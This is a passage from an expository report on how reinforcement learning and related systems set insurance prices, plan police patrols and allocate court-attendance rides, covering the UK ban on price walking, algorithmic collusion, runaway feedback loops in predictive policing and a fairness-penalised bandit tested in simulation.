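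In a simulated market where rivals changed their pricing, this method earned more profit than a version of current industry practice, without a worse mix of customers. But it can also charge people more for belonging to a group that the insurer wants less of, even if they cost the same to insure as other customers. Managers choose the target, and the algorithm does not change it.

These results all come from synthetic or company data, not live trials. There is little public evidence that insurers use reinforcement learning to set live prices. Treetanthiploet and colleagues describe the industry standard as supervised models whose predictions feed into an optimiser. Insurers often rebuild the models of market prices every month, so these systems are retrained predictors.

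Insurers can base prices on willingness to pay without reinforcement learning. Verschuren (2022), in *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets*, estimated how customers of a large Dutch motor insurer would respond to different renewal prices. The insurer tended to give high-risk customers larger increases, which would have biased a simple comparison, so Verschuren compared customers who had similar chances of receiving a given increase. The estimates suggested that the insurer could have earned substantially more while losing fewer customers, and that competitors' prices were crucial to whether customers stayed.

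### The UK ban on price walking

In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice formally complained to the UK's competition authority about the prices loyal customers paid in five markets, including home insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat customers, opened a study of home and motor insurance the following month.

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020) reports that most firms in its sample predicted how likely people were to buy or renew, and set each customer's profit margin accordingly. A firm might aim for profit, retention, sales or customer numbers, depending on its strategy at the time. Firms often discounted prices for new customers, sometimes to below cost. Many then raised the margin at each renewal, even after recovering the discount, a practice known as *price walking*. The table gives average prices for a typical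 risk.

| Type of cover | New customer | Customer for more than five years |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 |
| Contents only | £56 | £138 |

Six million customers paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average price for their risk. Older people were more exposed to these prices. Motor customers aged 65 or over had been with their insurer for more than four years on average, compared with less than two for those under 45. A firm that set prices by how long customers had stayed could therefore charge older people more without using their age.

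The FCA did not find that insurers made excessive profits overall. It estimated that they spent £2 billion a year attracting business, and thought customers probably paid for this through higher prices.

Since 1 January 2022, home and motor insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel. Insurers may still predict who is likely to stay, but they can no longer use that prediction to set a higher renewal price. In reinforcement learning terms, the rule limits the available actions, whatever algorithm the insurer uses.

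A developer can build in such a rule by removing forbidden prices before the system chooses. *ClauseLens* (Dong and Finlay, 2025) uses this technique in a simulator for reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. It looks up relevant legal clauses and blocks offers that would break them. For some other limits, it penalises breaches to keep their average rate low. Solvency breaches fell by 51%. Penalties like these would not be enough for the UK rule, which protects every renewing customer individually.

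An insurer can also comply by raising its prices for new customers. In the opening example, suppose the insurer quotes to n shoppers for each renewing customer and counts only this year's profit. Charging everyone £450 earns 5n + 47.5, and charging everyone £550 earns 1.5n + 127.5. The higher price is more profitable unless there are at least 23 shoppers for each renewing customer. Many respondents to the FCA's study warned of such increases, and some expected people to shop around less. Intelligent Insurer (2020) reported warnings from the consultancy Willis and the rating agency Moody's that competition could weaken and customers could be worse off. The FCA thought competition for new customers would keep prices down.

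The FCA predicted savings of £3.7 billion over ten years, then raised the figure to £4.2 billion after correcting an error in its code, according to its *General insurance pricing practices market study*.

### What the evaluation found

Four FCA economists later assessed the results in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). They used data from 2019 to early 2024 on about a tenth of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers.

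| Average price | Before 2022 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new minus existing | £20.76 | £109.19 |

In home insurance, the gap between existing and new customers' prices almost halved, from £95.38 to £49.17. Nearly all of this came from higher prices for new customers. Existing customers paid about the same as before, although the expected cost of claims rose from about £92 to £138 per contract. Without the rule, their prices might have risen too.

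The wider gap between new and existing customers' motor insurance prices is also consistent with less price walking. Existing customers are safer on average, so they should pay less than new ones, but before the ban they paid nearly as much.

To study the ban's effect, Chan and colleagues compared types of contract on which firms had raised margins steeply for each year a customer stayed, a practice called price walking, to types on which they had done so less or not at all. If the ban lowered prices, prices should have fallen more, or risen less, where price walking had been heavier. Comparing prices before and after 2022 would have mixed the ban's effect with those of the pandemic and inflation, and the rule covered every firm, so there were no unaffected firms to compare with.

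This method suggests that the ban lowered motor insurance prices by £6.63 per contract. That would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range of £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. The method found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, so the effect could be absent or too small to detect.

The ban therefore seems to have reduced price walking, but the evidence that it made insurance cheaper overall is weaker. The remaining £49 gap in home insurance does not prove that firms are breaking the rule, because existing customers may differ in risk or cost. When supervisors investigated firms with suspicious patterns, they generally found technical errors or an acceptable explanation.

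The evidence on quality is mixed. Cover limits rose, but motor customers also had to pay more towards a claim. Chan and colleagues found no decline in the number of features in standard contracts. Fairer Finance, a consumer research company, criticised the FCA for playing down the link between its rule and stripped-down insurance, citing research in which the number of "essentials" products had tripled. A rule that limits price gives firms a reason to change the product, so an evaluation has to measure both price and quality.

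### The case for price optimisation

Insurers have several reasons to set prices according to demand. Keeping a customer is usually cheaper than finding a new one. Verschuren cites estimates that attracting a customer can cost up to 12 or 20 times as much, so a well-aimed discount at renewal can save money. An insurer that considered only risk might also lose good customers to a slightly cheaper rival.

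Some customers gain as well. People who compare quotes every year can pay less than they cost to insure, and the FCA expected that its ban might hurt regular switchers, among others. The FCA also accepted that firms strengthen competition when they offer lower prices to people who would otherwise prefer another brand. It objected to firms charging more to people who did not know how the market worked. These customers never asked for another quote, so other firms could not compete for them.

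Insurance Thought Leadership's *Dynamic Pricing Gives Insurers a Competitive Edge* argues instead that prices based on annual reviews react too slowly to new risks such as hurricanes. This is a good reason to update cost estimates more often, but not to charge different prices to two people with the same estimated cost.

### US limits and guidance on AI

US regulators have responded to price optimisation by limiting the reasons insurers can charge people different prices. State laws generally require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. From 2014, states including Maryland, Ohio, California and Florida told insurers that pricing by willingness to pay broke this standard. In a 2015 white paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, similarly recommended that rates not depend on an individual's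 sensitivity to price, tendency to shop around or likelihood of complaining.

In the opening example, this approach would stop the insurer from using the renewing customer's 0.85 chance of staying as a reason to charge her £550. The UK rule would allow that price if the insurer would also charge it to a new customer with the same details.

A ban on setting prices for certain reasons is harder to enforce when a system learns from profit. A conventional insurer may have a separate model of price sensitivity, which a regulator can ask it to remove. A bandit does not need one, because its estimate of the profit at each price already reflects how often people accept. It can therefore learn to charge less sensitive groups more without scoring their sensitivity. A regulator would have to examine the reward, or compare the prices of customers with equal expected costs. A system that changed its pricing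 rule every week would also be hard to use in states where insurers must file their rates, often 60 to 90 days in advance.

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 asking insurers to keep a written programme for overseeing AI, including systems bought from other companies. Many states have since issued it. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics.

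The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It calls for fairness, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight in proportion to the risk. It covers uses such as motor insurance pricing, which the EU's AI Act does not class as high-risk, unlike life and health insurance pricing. Good records would help a supervisor find out which outcomes an insurer rewards. But neither the EIOPA opinion nor the NAIC bulletin sets a specific price ceiling like the UK's.

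### When several sellers learn at once

If several sellers use learning systems to set prices, the systems may learn to keep prices high without the sellers agreeing to do so. Economists call this *algorithmic collusion*, and Rawat credits Calvano and colleagues (2020) with showing it among independent pricing algorithms.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds. Each seller used Q-learning to estimate the long-run profit from each price, given all sellers' prices in the previous round. The sellers could not communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit. In most settings with two sellers, profits ended up roughly 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

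The researchers then made one seller cut its price to find out what kept prices high. The other seller cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. The first seller lost more from this response than it had gained from extra sales. The systems had learned a response that worked like a punishment, though the researchers had not programmed it.

The most common objection is that the systems needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. A company could train its system in a simulator first, but it would have to guess how rivals' systems behave. The simulated market was also very simple, with a few sellers, 15 possible prices and stable demand. The result depends on the algorithm, too. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell much closer to the competitive level when the systems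 also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

Later research has answered some of these doubts. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Margins rose at stations that appeared to have adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The data came from a real market, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and could not see whether it used reinforcement learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing systems built on large language models also reached high prices in simulation. Because these models are already trained, they did not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so.

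Collusion should be harder on insurance comparison websites than in these markets. Many insurers compete for each quote, and they learn about rivals' prices late and in aggregate, so an insurer's system cannot quickly detect and punish a price cut. Treetanthiploet and colleagues say the data are limited in this way to prevent anti-competitive behaviour. Faster or more detailed market data would help an insurer's system set better prices, but it would also weaken that protection.

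## Police patrols

Police departments that plan patrols with software mostly use crime forecasts. A typical product divides the city into small squares, predicts how many crimes will occur in each during the next shift, and directs officers to the squares with the highest predicted counts. This is supervised prediction, and the software becomes a retrained predictor once the department feeds the results of those patrols back into it. Researchers have also designed patrol systems that use reinforcement learning, but the three described at the end of this section exist only in simulation.

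### From a crime forecast to a patrol plan

A well-documented example is HunchLab, which the Philadelphia company Azavea developed and several US police departments used in live operations. Azavea explained the software to New York's police department in its *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response*. HunchLab combined hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs could include past crimes, the time of day, the weather and the distance to the nearest bar. The output was an expected number of crimes of each type, usually a small fraction, such as 0.02 robberies in one square during one shift.

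A forecast alone does not determine where to send a car, because someone has to decide how a likely robbery compares with a likely burglary. HunchLab therefore used two further numbers for each type of crime. The *severity weight* was the importance of preventing it, and the *patrol efficacy* was how much the department believed patrols could do about it. In simplified form, the priority of a square was

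priority = Σ expected crimes × severity × patrol efficacy

The same crime forecast can lead to different patrol priorities, depending on how a department weights crimes and how effective it believes patrols are. Suppose the forecast is 0.02 robberies in one square and 0.05 burglaries in another, and patrols are equally effective against both. If a robbery counts twice as much as a burglary, the burglary square ranks first, by 0.05 to 0.04. If a robbery counts five times as much, the robbery square ranks first, by 0.10 to 0.05. But if the department keeps the fivefold weight and believes that patrols prevent 40% of burglaries and only 10% of robberies, the burglary square ranks first again, by 0.02 to 0.01.

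Azavea described two common sources for the severity weights. Published estimates of what each crime costs society, such as those from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, cover only major crimes, while sentencing guidelines cover every crime. Azavea told the New York police that they had to supply these priorities, and called the choice "a rather moral question". According to Upturn, a US research and advocacy group, the company and the police department set the weights together.

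Azavea also argued that weighting crimes by their prison sentences would help reduce imprisonment, because patrols would go where they could prevent the crimes with the longest sentences. This holds only if patrols deter crime. If officers mostly make arrests, the same weights would send them where arrests lead to the most prison time.

The patrol efficacy values were the department's beliefs, and HunchLab did not learn them from patrol results. A related product suggested tactics to officers, and Upturn reports that HunchLab's developers hoped eventually to measure which tactics worked best. Choosing tactics by their measured results would be a bandit problem.

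### When patrols create the data

Azavea tested its forecasts on 90 days of crimes held back from training, and compared them with six simple methods that an analyst could use. But it could not test the patrol areas this way once officers were using them, because the patrols might change how many crimes occurred there. Patrols also change how many crimes the police find. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this second effect with a mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

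In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a coloured ball for each crime on record, one colour for each area. Each day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The officer patrols the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

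Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, and both areas have a crime rate of 0.5. The expected number of discoveries per day is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 in B. The new records therefore split 60 to 40, like the old ones, and seem to confirm that A has more crime, even though the imbalance comes entirely from where the officer went.

Ensign and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that, in the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, that value averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so a few chance discoveries in the first weeks can have a permanent effect.

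If the crime rates differ, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. Say the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52% of their time in B. In the urn, however, B's share of the new balls is always slightly larger than its share of the balls already there, so its share of the total keeps rising towards 100%.

The process may approach this limit extremely slowly. Ignoring chance, B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power of 1.1. If each area starts with 50 balls, A's count has to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting value before B holds 90% of the balls. The process is much faster when the rates are further apart or when the software discards old records, because each new record then has more influence.

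### Correcting the records

The correction is to discard some discoveries, with a larger share discarded in the area that officers visit more often. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and keeps the new record only if that ball has the other colour. In the example with equal crime rates, it keeps a discovery in A with probability 0.4 and one in B with probability 0.6. The expected additions are therefore equal, at 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 for A and 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B.

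Because both areas now gain balls at the same rate, the imbalance shrinks. After 100 additions the expected counts are 110 and 90, or 55% for A, and after 900 they are 510 and 490, or 51%. If the crime rates differ, the areas gain balls in proportion to those rates, and the urn's contents approach the same ratio in the long run.

The correction discards about half of the discoveries in this example. A department could instead keep every record and weight each one by the inverse of the chance of a patrol in that area, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

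Most departments also record crimes that residents report, which come in whether or not an officer is nearby. To see how much these reports help, Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They used past police records to set the starting number of balls for each area, and estimates of drug use based on public health data in place of the true crime rates. The area with the most records had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, but estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area.

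The table shows the share of patrols that the busiest area receives in the long run. The last column comes from applying the paper's formula to these rates.

| Busiest area compared with | In proportion to estimated drug use | Urn with discovered crimes only | Urn with discovered and reported crimes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest area | 56.7% | 100% | About 60% |
| Random area | 61.0% | 100% | About 66% |

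With reports from residents, one area gets moderately more patrols than it should, instead of all of them. If two areas have equal crime rates, the mixed urn reaches the correct equal split. To remove the remaining error, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered crimes and stop giving less weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit.

They also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, in 300 simulated years of patrols for each comparison. PredPol assumes that each crime, like an earthquake, temporarily raises the chance of another in the same area. Without the correction, its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. The corrected predictions were still noisy but varied around the right ratio. The correction changes only the software's input data, so a police department could apply it without access to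 the company's code.

### What the urn model assumes

The model assumes that both discoveries and reports reflect the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, which might make their correction fail. If people in one area distrust the police and are half as likely to report a burglary as people elsewhere, filtering the officers' discoveries will not correct for the missing reports.

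Patrols also have no effect on crime in the model. Azavea worried about the opposite bias, in which patrols prevent crimes in the forecast areas and so make those areas look safer than they are. It added data on places such as bars and schools partly for this reason. Which bias is larger probably depends on the type of crime, because patrols may find drug offences that nobody would have reported, while the burglaries they deter never enter the records.

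Reweighting discoveries also assumes that the officer chooses an area by lottery. A department that always patrols the highest-ranked squares has no discoveries from the other squares to reweight. Courts have a similar problem with bail, because they can observe behavior on release only among the people they release. Some random patrols would supply the missing data, much as random audits do for a tax office.

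The model's goal is to match each area's share of patrols to its share of crime, so an area with 60% of the crime should receive 60% of the patrols. This goal is a choice, which Ensign and colleagues justify by imagining a force with exactly enough officers to stop every crime. A smaller force might prefer to patrol where it prevents the most harm, which HunchLab's two extra numbers were meant to capture.

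### The crimes that ResourceRouter leaves out

HunchLab later became ResourceRouter, a product of the US company SoundThinking. In a policy document, SoundThinking (2023) accepts that forecasting some crimes can create runaway feedback loops, so the company leaves most of those crimes out of the forecast.

US crime statistics separate major offences such as homicide, robbery and burglary (Part I) from others such as drug offences, prostitution and public nuisance (Part II). SoundThinking considers Part II crimes much more vulnerable to "enforcement bias", because many of them enter the records only when an officer looks for them. It therefore leaves most Part II crimes out of ResourceRouter but keeps simple assault and vandalism. It also leaves out domestic violence and shoplifting, on the grounds that patrols do not affect them.

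This approach deals with the clearest cause of the loop and needs no estimate of how often officers visit each area. But it relies on the remaining records being accurate, and officers also discover some assaults and vandalism themselves. It also doesn't restrict what officers do when they arrive. Officers sent to prevent burglaries can still stop people and search them for drugs. The document describes what the company will "endeavor" to do and contains no measurements of bias before or after the exclusions.

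### The Philadelphia experiment

Temple University and the Philadelphia police tested patrols guided by HunchLab in an experiment that began in 2015. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, the researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In three of the groups, officers used HunchLab's forecasts for squares 500 feet wide, while the fourth group continued as usual.

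The first phase ran from June to August and targeted burglary and vehicle crime from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The second ran from November to January and targeted violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. The researchers reassigned the districts between phases. The table compares the results with those in the districts that continued as usual.

| Group | What officers did | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
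| Awareness | Heard the predicted areas at roll call and watched them when free | No significant difference | 56% higher |
| Marked car | Patrolled the predicted areas in a dedicated police car | 46% lower | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | Patrolled the predicted areas in a dedicated plain car, often in plain clothes | No significant difference | No significant difference |

CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective" overall. The fall in property crime suggests that a visible police car can deter burglars and car thieves, but it is not evidence that the forecasts helped. Testing the forecasts would have required another group with dedicated cars in places chosen some other way, such as from a map of past crimes. CrimeSolutions rates patrols at known hot spots as effective in reducing overall crime, so the cars might have done as well without the software. The awareness group came closest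 to testing the forecasts alone, since its officers received the forecasts but no extra car, and property crime there did not fall.

It is hard to see how the patrols could have caused the increases in violent crime. Telling officers about risky areas at roll call, for example, is unlikely to raise violence by half. The crime counts were probably small, since only a fraction of a crime is expected in a single square per shift, and a few extra incidents can then produce a large percentage increase. Two of the researchers later published an article on the "statistical powerlessness" of such small-scale trials.

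The researchers also recorded pedestrian stops and arrests to check what officers were doing. But every outcome CrimeSolutions reports is a count of crimes, so its rating doesn't reflect whether residents were stopped more often.

### Who uses these products

Police departments publish little about their software, so it is hard to count how many use it. *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins, 2023) concentrates on ResourceRouter and Geolitica (formerly PredPol). Geolitica claimed that its software helped protect about one in 30 people in the United States.

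Some departments have dropped a predictive policing product but kept the general approach. The Los Angeles police abandoned PredPol, but their plan for 2019 to 2021 still put "enhancing data-driven policing" first among its activities for reducing crime. The New York police tried out HunchLab, according to Upturn.

Purves and Jenkins see reasons for departments to want such tools. When commanders allocate patrols by instinct, their biases can affect the result and leave little trace. Some products also record how long officers spend in each area, which could help settle complaints about too much or too little policing. But Purves and Jenkins also recommend standards for departments and developers, and add that it may be unethical to use the software at all if those groups cannot meet them.

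### Patrol systems trained in simulation

Reinforcement learning can plan a whole shift, taking into account how one car's movements affect what the others should do. Three research teams have built such systems with very different rewards.

| Place simulated | What the system earns reward for | What the reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, US | Short waits after emergency calls | Any effect of patrols on crime |
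| Málaga, Spain | Visits to squares with many recorded crimes | Emergency calls |
| Singapore | Timely responses and time spent on patrol | How late a late response is |

Repasky, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch*, trained a system to move patrol cars and choose which car answers each call. The reward is the negative of the response time in minutes, with a further penalty for calls that drop out of a full queue. The simulation covered part of southwest Atlanta and used three cars and the locations of about 90,000 real calls.

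The average response took 9.39 minutes, compared with 11.7 when the simulated cars copied real patrol movements and answered calls in order. Nearly all of the gain came from learning which car to send. A version that learned only this, with cars patrolling at random, averaged 9.50 minutes. In both versions, the slowest 5% of calls still took 22 minutes or more.

An average can also hide which callers wait longer. In a busier simulated city, the system did well on calls that were quick to resolve but less well on longer ones. Repasky and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to prioritize quick calls because they free a car sooner.

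They then tried to make response times more equal between a small area with frequent calls and a larger, quieter area by changing how much each area's waiting time counted in the reward.

| Weight on the larger area | Average wait, small area | Average wait, larger area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the small area | 8.11 | 11.8 | 3.66 |
| Half that of the small area | 8.95 | 11.7 | 2.75 |

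The difference narrowed mainly because people in the small area waited longer. The larger area's average wait barely changed, although fewer of its calls dropped out of the queue. The direction of the change is surprising, because halving an area's weight should make its waiting times matter less. A department that used such weights would have to check the results for each area, because it could not tell from the weights alone who benefits.

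*Cooperative Patrol Routing* (Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte, 2025) plans eight-hour patrols in three districts of Málaga. Its first reward was the number of recorded crimes in each square that a patrol visited. All the patrols went to one high-crime square and stayed there. The researchers then divided the reward by the number of visits, and the patrols gathered in one high-crime neighbourhood instead. The final reward also includes a bonus for reaching new squares and a penalty for passing through places of little interest.

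With ten patrols, the system visited nearly all of the 3% of squares with the most crime in one district. In the largest district it visited 53% of them, while a simple rule of always moving to the neighbouring square with the most crime visited 81%. The team had already reduced the reward's penalties and doubled its bonuses for this district because the system otherwise struggled to learn, not because residents or police wanted something different there.

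The measure of success uses the same crime records as the reward, so it can't show whether the patrols would prevent crime. Drug offences are among the most common crimes in those records. ResourceRouter leaves drug offences out to avoid feedback loops, but the Málaga system would send patrols to the places where police have recorded them most.

For Singapore, Joe, Lau and Pan, in *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Solve Dynamic Bi-objective Police Patrol Dispatching and Rescheduling*, tried to balance emergency responses against a visible police presence. When an incident interrupts the planned patrols, the system chooses an officer to send and rearranges the schedule. The reward is

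reward = response score × presence afterwards − presence before

The response score is 1 if the officer arrives within the target time and 0.5 if late. The presence score measures time spent patrolling, with deductions for areas that receive less than their minimum patrol time. A separate constraint limits how much of the original schedule can change.

The 0.5 in this formula works like a weight between the two goals, although Joe and colleagues present the formula as a way to avoid choosing weights. Suppose presence is 0.80 before an incident. A late response that leaves presence unchanged has a reward of 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. A timely response that cuts presence to 0.70 has a reward of 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. The timely response would have the higher immediate reward as long as presence stayed above 0.40, half its original level.

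Joe and colleagues compared the formula with an ordinary, equally weighted sum in one police sector. The formula led to an average of 14.1 timely responses and a presence score of 0.71, compared with 9.5 and 0.80 for the weighted sum. They consider it reasonable to give up about 15 minutes of patrolling per officer for each extra timely response, but residents who value regular patrols might disagree.

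The tests used artificial incidents because the real data are classified. One team member works for a Singapore government agency, and the paper mentions work with security agencies to evaluate the method further. Of the three projects, this one comes closest to a live pilot.

None of the three rewards includes a penalty for stopping, searching or arresting people. Palma-Borda and colleagues assume that patrols become less effective if they stay in one area too long, but this reduces the benefit to the police and doesn't count the burden on residents. A department could subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each stop. If an hour of patrol earned 1 point and each stop subtracted 0.1, an hour with four stops would be worth 0.6 and an hour with twelve would be worth −0.2. To train a system this way, the department would need data on how often patrols lead to stops in each area, and someone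 would have to decide how many stops a faster response is worth.

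## Help with getting to court, and pretrial release

People charged with a crime in the United States either wait in jail until their case ends or go home and return for each hearing. If someone misses a hearing, the judge often issues a bench warrant, which orders the police to arrest that person at their next encounter. Some people miss court because they forget, and others because they can't get there. A public defender's office, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, could pay for rides, but probably not for everyone.

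Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, designed a contextual bandit to decide who gets a ride to court in a hypothetical programme. They tested it only in simulation, using records from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. Its objective penalises unequal spending on different groups, which most of the rewards for pricing and patrols do not.

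### Why rides go to people near the courthouse

An obvious rule is to offer rides to the clients whose expected attendance would rise most per dollar. Suppose a $10 ride would raise one client's chance of attending by 10 percentage points, and a $40 ride would raise another's by 30. The first ride gains 1 point per dollar and the second 0.75, so the first client has priority, although the second would benefit three times as much. With $40, the office could drive four clients like the first and expect 0.4 extra appearances, compared with 0.3 from one $40 ride. But the rule favours people who live close to the courthouse, because their rides cost less.

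In Santa Clara County, Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents do. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used 22,283 cases from 2017 to 2019 to work out who would have received help under the rule in 2019. With a budget of $80,000, an average of $7.40 would have been spent per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

To get these figures, the team used details such as age, race, distance and past attendance to predict whether each client would attend court without a ride. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone given a ride would attend. In the published version of *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with 65,193 court dates up to 2023 and a budget of $50,000 a year. Average spending was $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, a gap of 34%, up from 27%.

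### The utility function

The preprint gives an example of how an office could write down what it values. For each client,

value = (ride + c₁ × appearance) × (1 + c₂ × frequent contact)

Each of the three words is 1 if true and 0 if not. The office chooses c₁, the value of attending court relative to getting a ride, and c₂, the extra weight for people who often encounter the police. Those people are more likely to be jailed on an open warrant. If c₁ is 4 and c₂ is 0.5, the values are as follows.

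| Result | Little contact with police | Frequent contact with police |
|---|---|---|
| No ride, misses court | 0 | 0 |
| Ride, misses court | 1 | 1.5 |
| No ride, attends | 4 | 6 |
| Ride, attends | 5 | 7.5 |

The office then subtracts a penalty for unequal spending:

utility = average value − Σ λ × |average spending on the group − average spending on everyone|

The sum runs over the groups, and λ sets how much the office cares about each group's gap.

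If the office spends the same amount per client on two groups, the group with more expensive rides gets fewer of them. At $5 per client, half of a group gets a ride if each ride costs $10, but only an eighth does if each costs $40. The formula could penalise gaps in rides or in attendance instead of gaps in spending, so someone has to decide what to equalise. The published version warns that strictly equal spending could mean fewer rides overall and more people punished for missing court.

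### How the system finds a policy

Suppose first that the office knows how each kind of help would affect each type of client. It can then find the best policy with a *linear program*, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within limits. The unknowns are the probabilities of giving each type of client each kind of help. For each type, the probabilities must add up to 1, and average spending must stay within the budget. Ordinary software solves a problem with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five kinds of help in a second or two.

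If the only choice is a ride or nothing, and each client belongs to one group, the solution is a cut-off for each group. Clients get a ride if their gain per dollar exceeds their group's cut-off. A penalty for spending less on Vietnamese clients would lower the cut-off for that group.

With more options, ranking by gain per dollar can fail to produce the highest attendance. In an example adapted from the preprint, everyone has a 10% chance of attending without help. For a tenth of clients, a $1 voucher raises this to 30% and a $10 ride to 60%. For the rest, the voucher raises it to 12% and the ride to 20%. The voucher raises attendance more per dollar in both groups. But with a budget averaging $1 per client, giving everyone a voucher results in 13.8% attendance, while giving rides to the responsive tenth and nothing to the others results in 15%.

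In practice, the office would not know these effects in advance. The bandit starts with four clients and then repeats three steps for each new one:

1. It fits a model of attendance to the results so far.
2. It puts the model's estimates into the linear program to get a policy.
3. It gives the client the help that the policy selects and records whether the client attends.

The team tried three forms of exploration: a random choice 10% of the time, Thompson sampling, and the *upper confidence bound* method, which uses an optimistic estimate for each option and so favours those with little data.

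### The bandit compared with a randomised trial

Each simulated experiment had 1,000 clients, a budget of $5 per client and three options: a ride, a day's transit voucher or nothing. The team ran the simulation 2,000 times and compared the bandits with a trial that assigned help by lottery throughout.

Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method lost much less utility while learning than the trial did, and they also learned better policies. The full trial could also learn a nearly optimal policy, but many clients got help that suited them badly while it ran. Ending the trial early reduced this loss but led to worse policies.

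The penalty narrowed the spending gap but did not close it. With the upper confidence bound method, the shortfall in spending on Vietnamese clients, relative to the $5 average, fell from $3.36 to $2.21. With Thompson sampling, it fell from $2.19 to $1.21. The preprint gives λ as 0.004 in the main text and 0.0004 in an appendix. To bring one group's spending a dollar closer to the average, the office would give up four appearances per 1,000 clients at the first value and four per 10,000 at the second.

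The simulation used only part of the utility function. Its reward counted attendance and the spending gap, but gave no value to the ride itself and no extra weight to people in frequent contact with the police.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also changed the data to sharpen the trade-off. They lowered attendance without help from around 90% to 51%, which is closer to the rate in New York City, and set it at 71% for Vietnamese clients. A ride then raises the chance of attending from 51% to about 98%, a gain of 47 points, whereas a client who starts at 90% can gain at most 10. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that the bandits learn efficiently, but it is not a good guide to how much rides would help in Santa Clara.

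### What survey respondents preferred

To see how people would balance efficiency against equality, the team surveyed 136 Americans, recruited to match the adult population by sex, age and ethnicity. The survey described a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average. Respondents chose what share of the rides should go to Black clients, knowing that the most equal choice would not keep the most people out of jail.

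Most were willing to give up some efficiency. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half of the rides to go to Black clients. But opinions varied widely within each party, and Democrats more often chose a share above half. For the published version, the team asked 297 people about spending instead of rides. The average choice in both parties was close to equal spending, and opinions again varied widely.

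Equal rides and equal spending are different policies when one group's rides cost more. The two surveys are therefore clearer evidence for giving up some efficiency than for a particular penalty. The first survey also had only 136 respondents, so its percentages can be off by about 8 points in either direction through chance alone, and by more among respondents from one party.

A poll like this can show an office that a plan that ignores equality would go against what most respondents want, but it does not give the office authority to adopt the average answer. The respondents considered an imaginary place, would not have to live with the result, and had no mandate from the county. Many of them also wanted a different split from the average. The preprint presents the survey only as an illustration of how an agency might start to measure preferences.

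### Legal limits on using groups

In some contexts, US law bars an agency from aiming for parity between protected groups. According to the preprint, officials are also often not allowed to explicitly use race or ethnicity to allocate scarce resources. This is a serious problem for the method as simulated, because it sets a separate cut-off for each group, so two clients with the same expected gain per dollar could get different decisions because of their ethnicity.

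Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest using geography or socioeconomic status instead. A penalty for unequal spending between neighbourhoods would probably direct more money to Vietnamese clients who live far from court. It would also help their neighbours of other ethnicities, but not Vietnamese clients who live near the courthouse. If the office could afford rides for everyone who needed one, equal spending would no longer make much sense, because longer rides cost more.

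### Trials of reminders and transport

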